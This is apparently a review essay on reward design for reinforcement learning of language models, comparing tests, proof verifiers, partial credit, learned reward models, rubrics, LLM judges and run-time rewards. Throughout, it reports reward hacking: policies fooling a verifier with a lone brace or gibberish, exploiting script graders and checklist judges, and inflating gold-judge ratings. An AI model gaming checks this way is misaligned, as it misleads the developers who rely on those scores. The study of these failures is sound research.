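Once trained, a reward model can score programs for problems that have no tests. Zhu and colleagues added 20,000 generated problems without tests to DeepCoder and trained the smaller policy on the mixture. It reached 39.60%, about one point more than with DeepCoder alone. They describe this as a 14.64-point gain over the untrained model, achieved without any test cases, but training on DeepCoder alone produced most of that gain, and CodeScaler itself had learned from tests. On the same mixture, training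 with SkyworkRM collapsed, and the policy trained with AceCodeRM got steadily worse.

Hardware design has the same shortage of reliable tests. In *VERIRL*, Teng, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write Verilog, a language that describes circuits, and chose a reward model because simulation results were sparse and noisy. They had GPT-4o-mini write five to ten simulations for each problem and trained the reward model on pairs of programs whose pass rates differed by more than 0.4. Many programs failed every simulation, so they had a language model revise them and gave each original the average score of its revisions. This raised the number of usable pairs from 65,000 to 240,000.

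In a separate comparison, adding the revised scores raised first-attempt success from 53.2% to 65.3% on VerilogEval, a set of circuit problems. All these policies learned from a reward model. Teng and colleagues do not compare them with a policy trained directly on the simulations, so their results can't show whether replacing the raw signal was necessary.

### Repairs to large codebases

Tests for large codebases have more faults than tests for short programs, which gives a reward model more to correct. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained one for agents that fix reported bugs. They collected attempts by Qwen3-Coder and Claude 4 models on four sets of training tasks and labelled each attempt by whether it passed the tests that had failed before the fix. The reward model reads the whole record of an attempt and answers yes or no to whether it solved the task. Its score is

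s = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Shum and colleagues compared rewards from tests alone, from the reward model alone, and from both together. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GSPO, a variant of GRPO. The combined reward was 1 + s if the attempt passed the tests, s if it failed, and s − 0.5 if the agent did not finish, where s is the reward model's score.

The reward model's score s lies between 0 and 1, so a passing attempt never scores below a failing one, but adding s can narrow the gap between them. Suppose a faulty test accepts a wrong patch with s = 0.1 and rejects a correct one with s = 0.9. The combined rewards are 1.1 and 0.9, so the wrong patch scores 0.2 higher than the correct one, compared with 1 higher using the test result alone.

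On SWE-bench Verified, the policy trained on the combined reward solved 54.8% of tasks in one attempt, and the policy trained on tests alone solved 51.8%, a difference of about 15 of the 500 tasks. Training on the reward model alone produced faster progress at first but a lower final score than the combined reward. The table shows results on four other benchmarks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
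|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and reward model | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Reward model alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The reward model and the tests did about equally well on their own, and combining them improved results on every benchmark. The combination could have helped by reducing the effect of incorrect test results or by ranking attempts that all passed or all failed. Shum and colleagues did not separate these effects.

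The reward model in the last row was almost as good as another at choosing the best of several attempts, raising the success rate by 4.5 points in early trials compared with 4.7, but training on it collapsed. Shum and colleagues attribute the difference to two properties. The first is how often a model scores a successful attempt above a failed one, and the second is calibration, which means that about 90% of attempts scored 0.9 should succeed. The model that collapsed was worse on both, by 9.5 percentage points on the first, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

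A developer who tests reward models only on picking the best program might therefore choose the wrong one for training. Zhu and colleagues also found that their smallest version of CodeScaler, with 1.7 billion parameters, was worse than SkyworkRM at picking the best of eight programs. But the 8B policy trained with CodeScaler averaged 35.4%, compared with 32.0% for the one trained with SkyworkRM and the same safeguards.

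The final SWE-RM scored a successful attempt above a failed one 77% to 78% of the time on attempts by two Qwen3-Coder models. These pairs mix attempts at different tasks, so a reward model can do well partly by giving higher scores to attempts at easy tasks. This doesn't help in GRPO and GSPO, which compare attempts at the same task, so a better check for training would compare only those.

### Noise and sparseness

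CodeScaler's lead over its own labels suggests that errors are only part of what limits a pass-or-fail reward. Even an accurate one gives GRPO no signal when a whole group passes or fails. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, this happens in a group of eight with probability

p^8 + (1 − p)^8

This is 0.8% for a problem the policy solves half the time and 66% for one it solves once in twenty attempts. Better tests would not help with those groups. A graded reward could help, but it might introduce new errors.

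#### Credit for partial proofs

Researchers can separate the two effects by keeping the checker fixed and changing only how finely it scores failures. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, did this with a program verifier, a tool that tries to prove a program meets a written specification for every input. The programs were in Dafny, a language built for such proofs. For the duplicate-removal task, the specification might require the output to contain every number in the input exactly once and nothing else, which the neighbour-comparing function could not satisfy.

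The verifier divides the proof into obligations, such as showing that the output meets each requirement or that no step reads past the end of a list. Ma and colleagues' graded reward is the weighted share of these that the program satisfies, plus 2 if the whole proof succeeds. Suppose a program meets one of its two output requirements, which have a weight of 1, and satisfies all its safety obligations, which have a weight of 0.5. Its reward is

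(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

The researchers fix the list of obligations in advance, so the policy can't raise its score by substituting easier ones. A program that changes the specification loses a point and the bonus, and one that makes the verifier assume what it should prove loses three points.

The policy, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was trained on two tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of verified programs. In one task, it adds the missing proof steps to a correct program, and in the other, it writes both the program and the proof.

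| Training | Proof only | Program and proof |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference solutions | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Graded reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Both rewards came from the same verifier, so the difference can't be due to one being more accurate about which programs were correct. Ma and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on the test problems, which probably inflates all the trained scores, but a 22.5-point gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

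They attribute the gap to groups in which every attempt fails. But this doesn't explain why the graded reward helped a lot on one task and little on the other, when the untrained policy succeeded about equally often on both. Perhaps failures on the second task cluster on a few problems that the policy almost never solves. The graded reward also penalises cheating and failing to submit, while the pass-or-fail reward gives all failures zero, so some of the gain may come from those penalties.

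Both runs on the second task used a separately trained model to help finish proofs, but it contributed little to the gap. The graded run still reached 88.7% without it.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that what a proof guarantees depends on its specification. The policy had to fix a bug in real software and prove properties of a simplified model of the fix. It completed the proof for 88.1% of the held-out tasks, but its patch passed the project's own tests for only 72.5%. The proof applied to the simplified model, so it could succeed even when the patch was wrong.

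#### Credit for each test passed

Ordinary test suites also allow partial credit, since a program may pass some tests and fail others. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 7,400 contest problems, sampling ten responses per problem and letting it revise its program up to three times after seeing the test results. With a pass-or-fail reward, 60% to 70% of the groups gave no signal. Rewarding the share of tests passed left far fewer groups without a signal but produced a worse policy on the harder benchmarks.

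Easy tests explain much of this. For 53% of the problems, the untrained policy's programs passed over 90% of the tests more than 80% of the time. Suppose a problem has 18 easy tests and two hard ones. A program that passes all the easy tests and neither hard one scores 0.90, the same as a program that passes 16 easy tests and both hard ones, even though the second program may contain the idea the problem requires.

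Wang and colleagues therefore propose VeRPO, which gives test j the weight

w_j = e^(−α × ρ_j) / (N_j + δ)

Here ρ_j is the share of the group's programs that pass the test, and N_j is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate. α sets how strongly the weights favour hard tests, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With α = 1, if the policy's programs pass the easy tests 90% of the time and the hard ones 10% of the time, the first program above scores 0.41 and the second 1.27. VeRPO adds this score to a pass-or-fail reward for the final program.

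The table gives the share of problems solved, with revisions allowed. The Codeforces problems come from a collection called CodeElo.

| Reward | HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 91.23% | 60.91% | 30.50% | 31.61% |
| Share of tests passed | 91.69% | 59.45% | 29.64% | 29.41% |
| Weighted tests only | 92.31% | 62.12% | 31.14% | 37.62% |
| VeRPO (both) | 93.14% | 62.52% | 33.07% | 40.44% |

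The largest gain over pass-or-fail rewards, 8.83 points on Codeforces, comes partly from VeRPO's partial credit for individual tests and partly from its preference for solutions that need fewer revisions. A version with that preference but no partial credit reached 34.68%, so partial credit accounts for roughly 5.8 of the points.

AceCodeRM also gives graded scores, but it did not match the tests in this study either. When the policy had only one attempt, VeRPO averaged 1.26 points higher than the pass-or-fail reward and 2.18 points higher than AceCodeRM, so AceCodeRM was about 0.9 points below pass or fail. When revisions were allowed, training on AceCodeRM collapsed.

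Partial credit provides more training signal but makes the reward somewhat less accurate. If only a correct program is useful, every point for a program that fails a test is a deliberate false positive. GRPO also magnifies small differences between failures. If seven failing programs score 0.05 and an eighth scores 0.15, the eighth gets the same advantage as if it were the only correct program in the group. This helps if the program is closer to a solution, but does harm if it only passed more easy tests.

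*RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) limits the risk in a reward designed mainly for run time. A response with no usable code gets −0.05, code that doesn't compile gets 0, code that crashes gets 0.05, and code that runs but gives a wrong answer gets 0.10. Every correct program gets at least 0.15, so it outranks all the failures in its group.

#### Rewards that never run the program

A developer can also give graded feedback without running tests. *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in a sequence of blanks over several passes instead of writing from left to right. On hard problems these models almost never passed the tests, so the test reward stayed near zero throughout training.

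The researchers compared it with four automatic rewards that don't require running the code and aren't learned from preferences. The simplest checks only that the response contains extractable code. The second checks that the code has valid syntax, and the third measures its similarity to a reference solution. The fourth uses Pylint, a tool that analyzes Python code and deducts points for likely bugs, unused variables and poor style.

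They used these rewards to train two diffusion models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder. A problem counted as solved only if all three sampled programs passed its tests.

| Reward | DiffuCoder: HumanEval | DiffuCoder: MBPP | DiffuCoder: LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder: HumanEval | Dream-Coder: LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 53.9% | 60.8% | 14.9% | 69.1% | 3.6% |
| Extractable code | 65.2% | 57.7% | 14.0% | 68.3% | 8.1% |
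| Valid syntax | 52.0% | 58.3% | 7.3% | 67.5% | 7.7% |
| Similarity to reference | 65.7% | 60.2% | 13.8% | 70.3% | 7.5% |
| Pylint score | 67.1% | 61.7% | 15.5% | 70.9% | 4.0% |

The researchers conclude that rewards computed without running the code often make training more stable than test results do, and that the Pylint reward is the most reliable of them. On HumanEval, the Pylint reward beat test results by 13 points, but a reward for extractable code beat them by 11, even though it contains no information about whether a program works. On DiffuCoder's other benchmarks, the Pylint reward led by less than one point. The HumanEval gain is therefore not strong evidence that the Pylint reward identifies good programs.

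Another experiment kept the test reward but made success more common by revealing part of the reference solution during training and asking DiffuCoder to fill in the rest. Revealing the first half raised its HumanEval score, measured without hints, from 53.9% to 68.9%, slightly above the result with Pylint. Since the tests hadn't changed, the original problem was probably too few successes rather than too many false verdicts. But the effect varied greatly with the type of hint, and revealing a random half of the solution raised the score to only 54.5%.

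### Qualities that tests do not measure

Programmers also care whether code is readable and easy to change. In the duplicate-removal task, the one-line program and the commented ten-line loop both pass every test, so they get the same test reward. For judging these qualities, the preferences of the people who will maintain the code are more relevant than test results, even if those people sometimes disagree.

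Pylint measures part of readability by checking naming and layout conventions, but it can't detect whether a name describes what a variable holds. Ouyang and colleagues scored the trained diffusion models only on tests, so they did not find out whether including style in the reward made the code more readable.

Reward models trained on test results give different scores to programs that all pass, but their training data doesn't show which passing program is better. When every program in a group is correct, CodeScaler still moves the policy towards whatever features it associates with correctness. These features may be unrelated to readability.

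People can also misjudge whether code is correct, especially if they read it without running it. Zhu and colleagues cite BigCodeArena as evidence that general preference-based reward models have limits when scoring code. That project collected people's judgements of programs along with the results of running them.

Using the method of Shum and colleagues, a developer could add a readability score between 0 and 1 to a test reward of 0 or 1. A failing program, however readable, would then never outrank a passing one. But if every program in a group passes, their rewards would differ only in readability, and standard GRPO would again magnify small differences.

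None of these studies compared a policy trained on programmers' choices between programs with the same policy trained on test results. In the nearest comparison, SkyworkRM did worse than the tests, but it is a general reward model, and one trained on experienced programmers' judgements might do better. A proper comparison would start both runs from the same model, use the same problems, and measure how often each reward is wrong on the same set of programs. Stronger tests would then score the trained policies' code for correctness, and reviewers who don't know which policy wrote it would rate its readability.

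## Other tasks: automatic checks compared with learned rewards

Tasks outside programming differ in how much of a good response a program can check. A program can compare a mathematics answer with a key or inspect the files and settings left by a finished computer task, but it can measure little of what makes a short story good. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward system that used rules to score responses to questions with a definite answer and a model to compare free-form answers with a reference. For requests such as creative writing, a reward model scored the response without a reference.

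### Mathematics

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the same arrangement as TinyV, in which a language model rechecks answers that the rules reject. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using the Math-Verify library either alone or backed up by one of three small language models. The first was a general reasoning model from DeepSeek, and the second was the same model fine-tuned on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. The third, general-verifier, was a model that a separate project had trained to check answers.

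The table shows the share of the rules' wrongful rejections that each model reversed in a test on fixed answers, and the policy's performance after training on three question sets. DeepScaleR and Skywork-OR1 contain mathematics questions, and WebInstruct-Verified covers subjects such as physics and finance.

| Second check | Wrongful rejections reversed | DeepScaleR: six maths benchmarks | Skywork-OR1: six maths benchmarks | WebInstruct-Verified: GPQA-Diamond |
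|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rules only) | 0% | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Untuned DeepSeek model | 49% | 57.3% | – | – |
| Fine-tuned DeepSeek model | 62% | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| general-verifier | 86% | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |

Adding the untuned model as a second check raised the average score by 2.3 points and the training time by 25.7%. The gain is surprisingly large, since the second check lowered the false-negative rate only from 6.5% to 3.2% on a stronger model's answers to DeepScaleR questions. As with TinyV, the correct answers that were rejected may have clustered on certain questions. Some of the gain may also be luck, because Huang and colleagues took the best checkpoint of each run and did not report how much repeated runs vary.

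The fine-tuned verifier did better than the untuned one on the fixed set of answers, but training with it produced a worse policy. Near step 450, the policy learned to fool it by answering with a single opening brace or a long stretch of gibberish. Ordinary wrong answers rarely look like that, so a test on ordinary answers could not reveal the weakness. On WebInstruct-Verified, the rewards diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts after about 200 steps, and the policy scored slightly below the 36.4% it had reached before training.

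General-verifier was even more accurate and trained good policies on all three collections, so higher accuracy didn't cause this failure. Direct attacks didn't predict it either. Empty symbols fooled the untuned model 23.6% of the time and the fine-tuned one 29.5%, yet the policy exploited only the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the untuned model. But the same policy exploited the fine-tuned model with much the same trick, so what a policy happens to try may matter too.

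The verifier that resisted exploitation in this study, xVerify, gives only a verdict. During training, its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared policies trained with rule-based and model-based verifiers, and found that a strong model-based verifier became highly important when answers were difficult to verify. But Gupta and Joshi report that training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

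#### Rewards that do not use the answer key

These verifiers all compare an answer with a key, whereas a general reward model scores a response only on how good it looks. *Tulu 3* tested whether adding a reward model's scores to an answer check helps. The developers trained on GSM8K with PPO at six KL penalty strengths, using either the check alone or the check plus the scores. The check alone gave better GSM8K results, and adding the scores made the averages across all benchmarks more erratic. The developers call this scatter in the benchmark results noise, but they did not count how many of the reward model's scores were wrong.

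Shum and colleagues improved their policies on coding tasks by adding a reward model's scores to test results. Their reward model had learned to predict test results on the same kind of task, whereas a general reward model may also reward tone, length and layout, which don't affect whether a GSM8K answer is correct.

*Tulu 3* got its best results by starting PPO's additional network, which estimates the expected reward, as a copy of a general reward model. The reward model's mistakes do less harm here than in the reward itself, because the estimate is only what the actual reward is compared with, and the network keeps learning from the answer check.

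DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that policies tend to exploit such models in large-scale training, and that retraining the reward model takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek instead trained R1-Zero with rules that checked the answer and the format, and the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps. Rules can therefore support very long training, though this result alone doesn't show how much worse a learned reward would have done.

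Gupta and Joshi report evidence for DeepSeek's first reason. Agrawal and colleagues trained a small policy on scores from a process reward model, which rates the individual steps of a solution. The policy's GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. They avoided this by using the process reward model only when every response in a group had failed the answer check, so that a response that merely looked correct could not outscore a correct one.

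Automatic checks can have loopholes too. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark where a model should infer a general rule from examples, such as "all red shapes belong to group A". The checker tests only whether the resulting labels are right. After training with RLVR, some models listed a label for each example instead of finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

A developer with no answer key can treat the policy's most common answer as the key. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, 37% of these keys and 92% of the rewards were correct at the start of training. The rewards can be correct even when the key is wrong. For example, if the correct answer is 12 and the policy's most common answer is 7, a response of 9 matches neither and correctly gets no reward. The rewards can become less accurate later, because training makes the most common answer more common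 whether or not it is right. In a longer run from another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the rewards themselves kept rising.

### Computer use

A script can check whether a computer task succeeded, for instance by opening a spreadsheet and reading one cell, but usually a person has to write the script for each task. The script also gives a single verdict on an attempt that may involve dozens of clicks. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, added a reward model that judges every step. For each step, the reward is

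outcome + (v₁ + v₂ + v₃) / 3

The outcome is +1 if the script finds that the attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed. Each v is one of three separate verdicts by the reward model, +1 for a helpful step and −1 for a mistake. Suppose an agent opens the right file, then deletes the wrong row and fails the task. If all three verdicts are correct for both steps, opening the file earns −1 + 1 = 0 and deleting the row earns −1 − 1 = −2. With the script alone, both steps would earn −1.

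The reward model also learns during training. Its reward for each verdict is the step's reward multiplied by the verdict, so the reward is higher when the verdict agrees with the script's outcome and the other verdicts.

Wang and colleagues then trained a policy using only the improved reward model's outputs as rewards. This policy did better than one trained only on the scripts' outcomes, and training on both worked best. They published the comparison as learning curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

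The reward model's advantage over the scripts probably came from giving the agent feedback on which steps to repeat, much as partial credit helped with programs and proofs. Its verdicts on individual steps agreed with the majority verdict of a stronger model 91.3% of the time. After training, those verdicts predicted the script's outcome correctly only 60.4% of the time, so the advantage did not come from recognising success better than the scripts did.

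The scripts were still necessary because their outcomes helped train the reward model. In the full system, which used both rewards and adjusted task difficulty, the policy's success rate rose from 40.4% to 52.1% on the kinds of task it had trained on, and from 16.1% to 21.3% on two categories it had not trained on.

Agents can also exploit grading scripts. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 13 leading models on tasks with tools, in which the models exploited script-based graders at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Making the graders more secure cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the real success rate, so at least some of these errors are easy to fix once someone has found them.

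### Instruction following

Suppose a user asks for a description of a bicycle that a six-year-old could understand, in under 100 words and without mentioning the price. A program can count the words and search for a price, but it can't check whether a six-year-old would understand the text.

Training with *Tulu 3*'s automatic checks raised the smaller model's score on IFEval, which tests constraints like the last two, from 81.1% to 82.4%. Some runs reached 84.8% but tended to do worse on other benchmarks. The developers also found cases of over-optimization, which is possible because a response can meet every constraint and still describe a bicycle poorly.

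*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to requirements that need judgement. A language model turns each instruction into a list of requirements, each as objective as possible and limited to one aspect of quality. For the bicycle, one requirement might be that the description avoids technical terms. Narrow questions should be easier to answer correctly than a single question about overall quality. The paper focuses particularly on false positives, which it describes as often more harmful to training than false negatives.

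The paper compared two ways of having a language model write the lists. Asking the model directly produced items that read more naturally. Giving it several candidate responses first produced more objective and narrowly focused items, perhaps because the candidates showed how a response could fail.

According to Gupta and Joshi, the judge with checklists was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench, yet it trained better policies. This may be because RewardBench's pairs don't resemble the responses that a policy generates in training. A checklist may also reduce the effect of a single mistake. If a reward averages five items, one wrong verdict changes it by 0.2, whereas a wrong verdict changes a single pass-or-fail reward by 1.

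Policies could still exploit the checklists. In early experiments, some learned to write a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. For example, a judge might tick several items for a sentence that promises a short and simple description of a bicycle, even though the sentence describes nothing.

### Science and medicine

Questions in science often have a reference answer but many correct ways to phrase it, which is why rule-based checkers reject so many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a way to use the reference without any checker. The policy writes its reasoning, and the reward is the probability that the policy itself then gives to the reference answer:

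VeriFree: p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n

RLPR: (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_n) / n

Here p₁ to p_n are the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Suppose after some line of reasoning the policy would write the reference answer 30% of the time. An exact-match check would give a reward of 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. The average reward is the same if only one answer is correct, but VeriFree removes the randomness of sampling the final answer.

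VeriFree's product of token probabilities is very sensitive to wording. If a three-token reference has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, because the policy is more likely to generate a different last word, the product is 0.07 and RLPR's average is 0.60. On general questions, with human labels as the standard, RLPR's score ranked a correct response above an incorrect one about 90% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 61% for a rule-based verifier and 69% for a model-based one.

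These probability-based rewards use no judge that the policy could exploit, and a single brace in place of an answer gets no reward by itself. But they still give correct paraphrases too little reward, and listing equivalent answers helped VeriFree only slightly. They are also of little use for a medical question whose best answer depends on what a response includes, what it warns against and how clearly it explains both.

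Developers have therefore trained medical models on rubrics. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might ask whether the response tells the patient when to call an ambulance. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2026), policies scored 35.9 on the medical benchmark HealthBench when the rubric's writer had a reference answer, and 32.0 when the writer had none. So expert knowledge of the right answer still mattered, even though the reward never compared the response with the reference.

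*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) followed such training. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the policy newly gained credit for some criteria under a weak medical judge, and the share of these credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training.

That growth doesn't prove that the policy learned to mislead the judge. The policy may instead have run out of easy improvements while the judge's error rates stayed the same. With a false-positive rate of about 10% and a false-negative rate of about 7%, 39% of the weak judge's new credits would be wrong if the responses met 15% of the criteria in question, and 65% if they met just under 6%.

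A strong judge showed no such growth, but when other judges compared responses without seeing the rubric, they still preferred the untrained model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge was applying the rubric accurately, so the problem was probably what the rubric left out. For example, a list of facts to include does not reward a policy for being brief or for putting the most urgent advice first.

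Rubrics that omit criteria do less harm than rubrics whose criteria reward the wrong behavior. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, reversing the criteria lowered a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, whereas incomplete rubrics lowered it gradually. Gupta and Joshi compare reversed criteria to a negative J and incomplete rubrics to a smaller positive J.

### Open-ended writing

A short story has no reference answer, and even a careful rubric covers only part of what readers enjoy, so the reward usually comes from a learned model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu et al., 2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't, using a stronger "gold" judge as a proxy for true quality.

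Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited the non-reasoning judges at every size. Policies trained with the reasoning judges also got high ratings from the gold judge, but they did so by learning to fool it as well. Their outputs reached an 89.6% win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2. The exploitation was harder to notice with the better judges because it also inflated the gold judge's ratings, which were used to measure progress. Only a judgement that doesn't share the models' weaknesses, such as that of human readers, could expose it.

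DeepSeek limited training on preference-based rewards because more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. The last stage of training in *DeepSeek-R1* lasted 1,700 steps and used these rewards for general requests only in the final 400. The company had also tried to improve the preference labels. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the two responses in each pair four times in random order, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear average preference. They also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length across the dataset.

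Matched lengths make it harder for the reward model to learn that longer is better, but none of these steps affects a consistent bias in DeepSeek-V3, such as one towards headings.

The final stage raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general requests, from 62.1% to 87.6%, and the Arena-Hard score from 75.6% to 92.3%. The MATH-500 score rose by only 1.9 points. Language models judge the answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, and DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the preference pairs using Arena-Hard's judging prompt. The large gains show that the policy learned what such judges reward, and human readers might have seen a smaller improvement.

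### What makes a task suit a check

A preference can be checked automatically if people can say exactly what they want. DeepSeek's early reasoning models mixed English and Chinese, which readers disliked. *DeepSeek-R1* added the share of words in the target language to the reward, rather than training a reward model on this preference. This slightly lowered benchmark performance but made the reasoning easier to read. It worked because the share of words in one language is close to what the readers wanted, whereas no similar count comes close to measuring how good a story is.

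Rules also work less well when a question has many acceptable answers. A rule can match a number written in a few formats, but not every correct explanation of a physical process. Replacing the rule with a judge reduces false negatives but adds false positives, which Gupta and Joshi argue are dangerous only if the policy can trigger them. A judge that makes scattered mistakes may be better than a rule that rejects half of all correct answers, as general-verifier was in science.

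The choice also depends on how long the developer intends to train. A learned reward may be accurate enough for DeepSeek's 400 steps but fail over 10,000, because each further step gives the policy more chances to find and exploit an error in the reward. Developers who train for longer need a way to detect this. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of rubric rewards in which an auditing agent that could not see the judge's verdicts flagged all six runs where the policy had exploited the judge.

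## Run time, clicks, user ratings and forecasts as rewards

A computer can also record a reward without judging the response. It can time a program, count the clicks on an advertisement, log a user's thumbs-up, or wait to see whether a predicted event happens. Each recording still varies by chance, and it may not capture what the designers want. If the recordings vary independently, the average of n of them has an expected squared error of

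b² + σ² / n

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single recording, and b is the bias, meaning the gap between the long-run average and the quantity the designers care about. More recordings shrink the second term but not the first.

### Run time

In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeatedly timed unchanged programs on machines that were also running training. A program's rank among a fixed set of human solutions changed by 41.2 percentile points on average.

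Suppose two correct versions of the duplicate-removal function take 40 and 43 milliseconds on average, and each timing has a standard deviation of 6 milliseconds. The difference between one timing of each has a standard deviation of 6 × √2 = 8.5 milliseconds, so the slower function looks faster 36% of the time. If we average ten timings of each, the standard deviation falls to 2.7 milliseconds and the slower function looks faster 13% of the time. With a hundred timings of each, the slower function looks faster in about one in 5,000 comparisons.

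Interruptions can only lengthen timings, so a median can work better than a mean. Five timings of 41, 42, 42, 43 and 95 milliseconds have a mean of 52.6 but a median of 42. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) uses the median of several trials to reward fast GPU programs.

Larger inputs also reduce the relative effect of timing noise. If a list 100 times as long makes both functions take 100 times as long, the gap between them grows from 3 to 300 milliseconds, while a brief interruption adds the same delay as before. Larger inputs also reduce the bias from timing programs on lists much shorter than users' lists.

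Repeating a measurement doesn't help if the machine is slow for an hour, because all the timings share the same error. Chambon and colleagues therefore ran programs in isolation on separate machines and corrected the timings for gradual changes in the machines' speed. The correction raised the rank correlation between old and new timings of the same programs from 0.54 to 0.96.

*Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) counts the instructions the processor executes instead of measuring run time, which avoids most of the variation in timing. But Chambon and colleagues point out that instruction counts can diverge from run time, so this method reduces random error while introducing some bias.

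### Correctness before speed

Rewarding speed alone can favor wrong programs, since a function that immediately returns an empty list is faster than any correct one. When Chambon and colleagues used this reward, the policy ended up solving none of the test problems. Adding a speed score to a correctness score still gave fast wrong programs some credit. With the combined reward, 36% to 42% of programs were correct, compared with 46% or 47% under the best rewards.

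*Making Execution Time a Trainable Reward for Code Generation*, an ICML 2026 paper, compares run times only among correct programs. It adds tests with large inputs to competition problems so that correct human solutions differ clearly in run time. A correct program earns either a graded score for its rank among the human solutions or a binary reward for reaching the top ranks. The best binary reward raised the share of Qwen 2.5 7B's programs that were both correct and fast from 18.1% to 27.7%, while preserving most of the model's score for correctness alone.

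Chambon and colleagues describe the same approach in more detail and report higher final scores. They began with 12,275 competition problems and kept 1,302 whose human solutions differed enough in speed. With the new tests, 48.2% of problems met that standard, compared with at most 3.8% with the original tests, which took 0.09 seconds on average. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 7B on 302 held-out problems. The last three columns count only correct programs that ranked among the fastest 50%, 30% or 10% of human solutions.

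| Reward | Correct | Fastest 50% | Fastest 30% | Fastest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| Correctness, new tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% | 2.7% |
| Correctness, then raw run time, original tests | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.3% | 2.3% |
| Correctness, then raw run time, new tests | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% | 3.6% |
| Correctness, then graded rank | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% | 4.2% |
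| Correct and in the fastest 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% | 6.0% |

The binary reward added 10.7 points in the "fastest 50%" column compared with rewarding correctness on the same new tests. Chance is unlikely to explain this gain, since a single run's score in that column has a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 points.

Chambon and colleagues suggest that coarse rewards work better than graded ones because they filter out timing noise. Even on the isolated machines, repeated timings moved a program's rank by about three percentile points. A shift that small hardly ever changes the binary reward of a program near the 60th percentile, but it always changes a graded reward slightly. The binary reward also gives a slow correct program no more reward than a wrong one, which puts more pressure on the policy to write fast code. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

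Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the effect of noise. They trained a policy on problems where the human solutions barely differed in speed, so chance accounted for more of the timing differences. After 5,000 steps, it scored 43.5% lower in relative terms in the "fastest 30%" column than a policy trained on problems whose solutions varied widely in speed. The problems with little variation also gave the policy less to learn about speed, so noise may explain only part of the gap.

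The gain in speed carried over to LiveCodeBench, where the median passing program from the policy trained with the binary reward was faster in 68.5% of comparisons with that of the policy trained on correctness and the original tests. However, the share of correct programs fell from 44.2% to 40.6%.

#### Measuring speed against an expert

Jing and colleagues, whose method RLPF gives failing programs partial credit, reward a correct program mainly for how much of the gap it closes between a simple baseline and an expert's version:

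(baseline time − program's time) / (baseline time − expert's time)

They limit this score to between 0 and 1, then add 0.16 if the program beats the baseline and 0.10 if it at least matches the expert. If the baseline takes 10 seconds, the expert's program takes 2 seconds and the policy's program takes 4 seconds, the reward is (10 − 4)/(10 − 2) + 0.16 = 0.91. The formula puts tasks of different lengths on one scale, but it magnifies timing noise when the expert's program is only slightly faster than the baseline. A timing error of 6 milliseconds changes the score by 0.001 if the expert's program is 6 seconds faster, and by 0.6 if it is 10 milliseconds faster.

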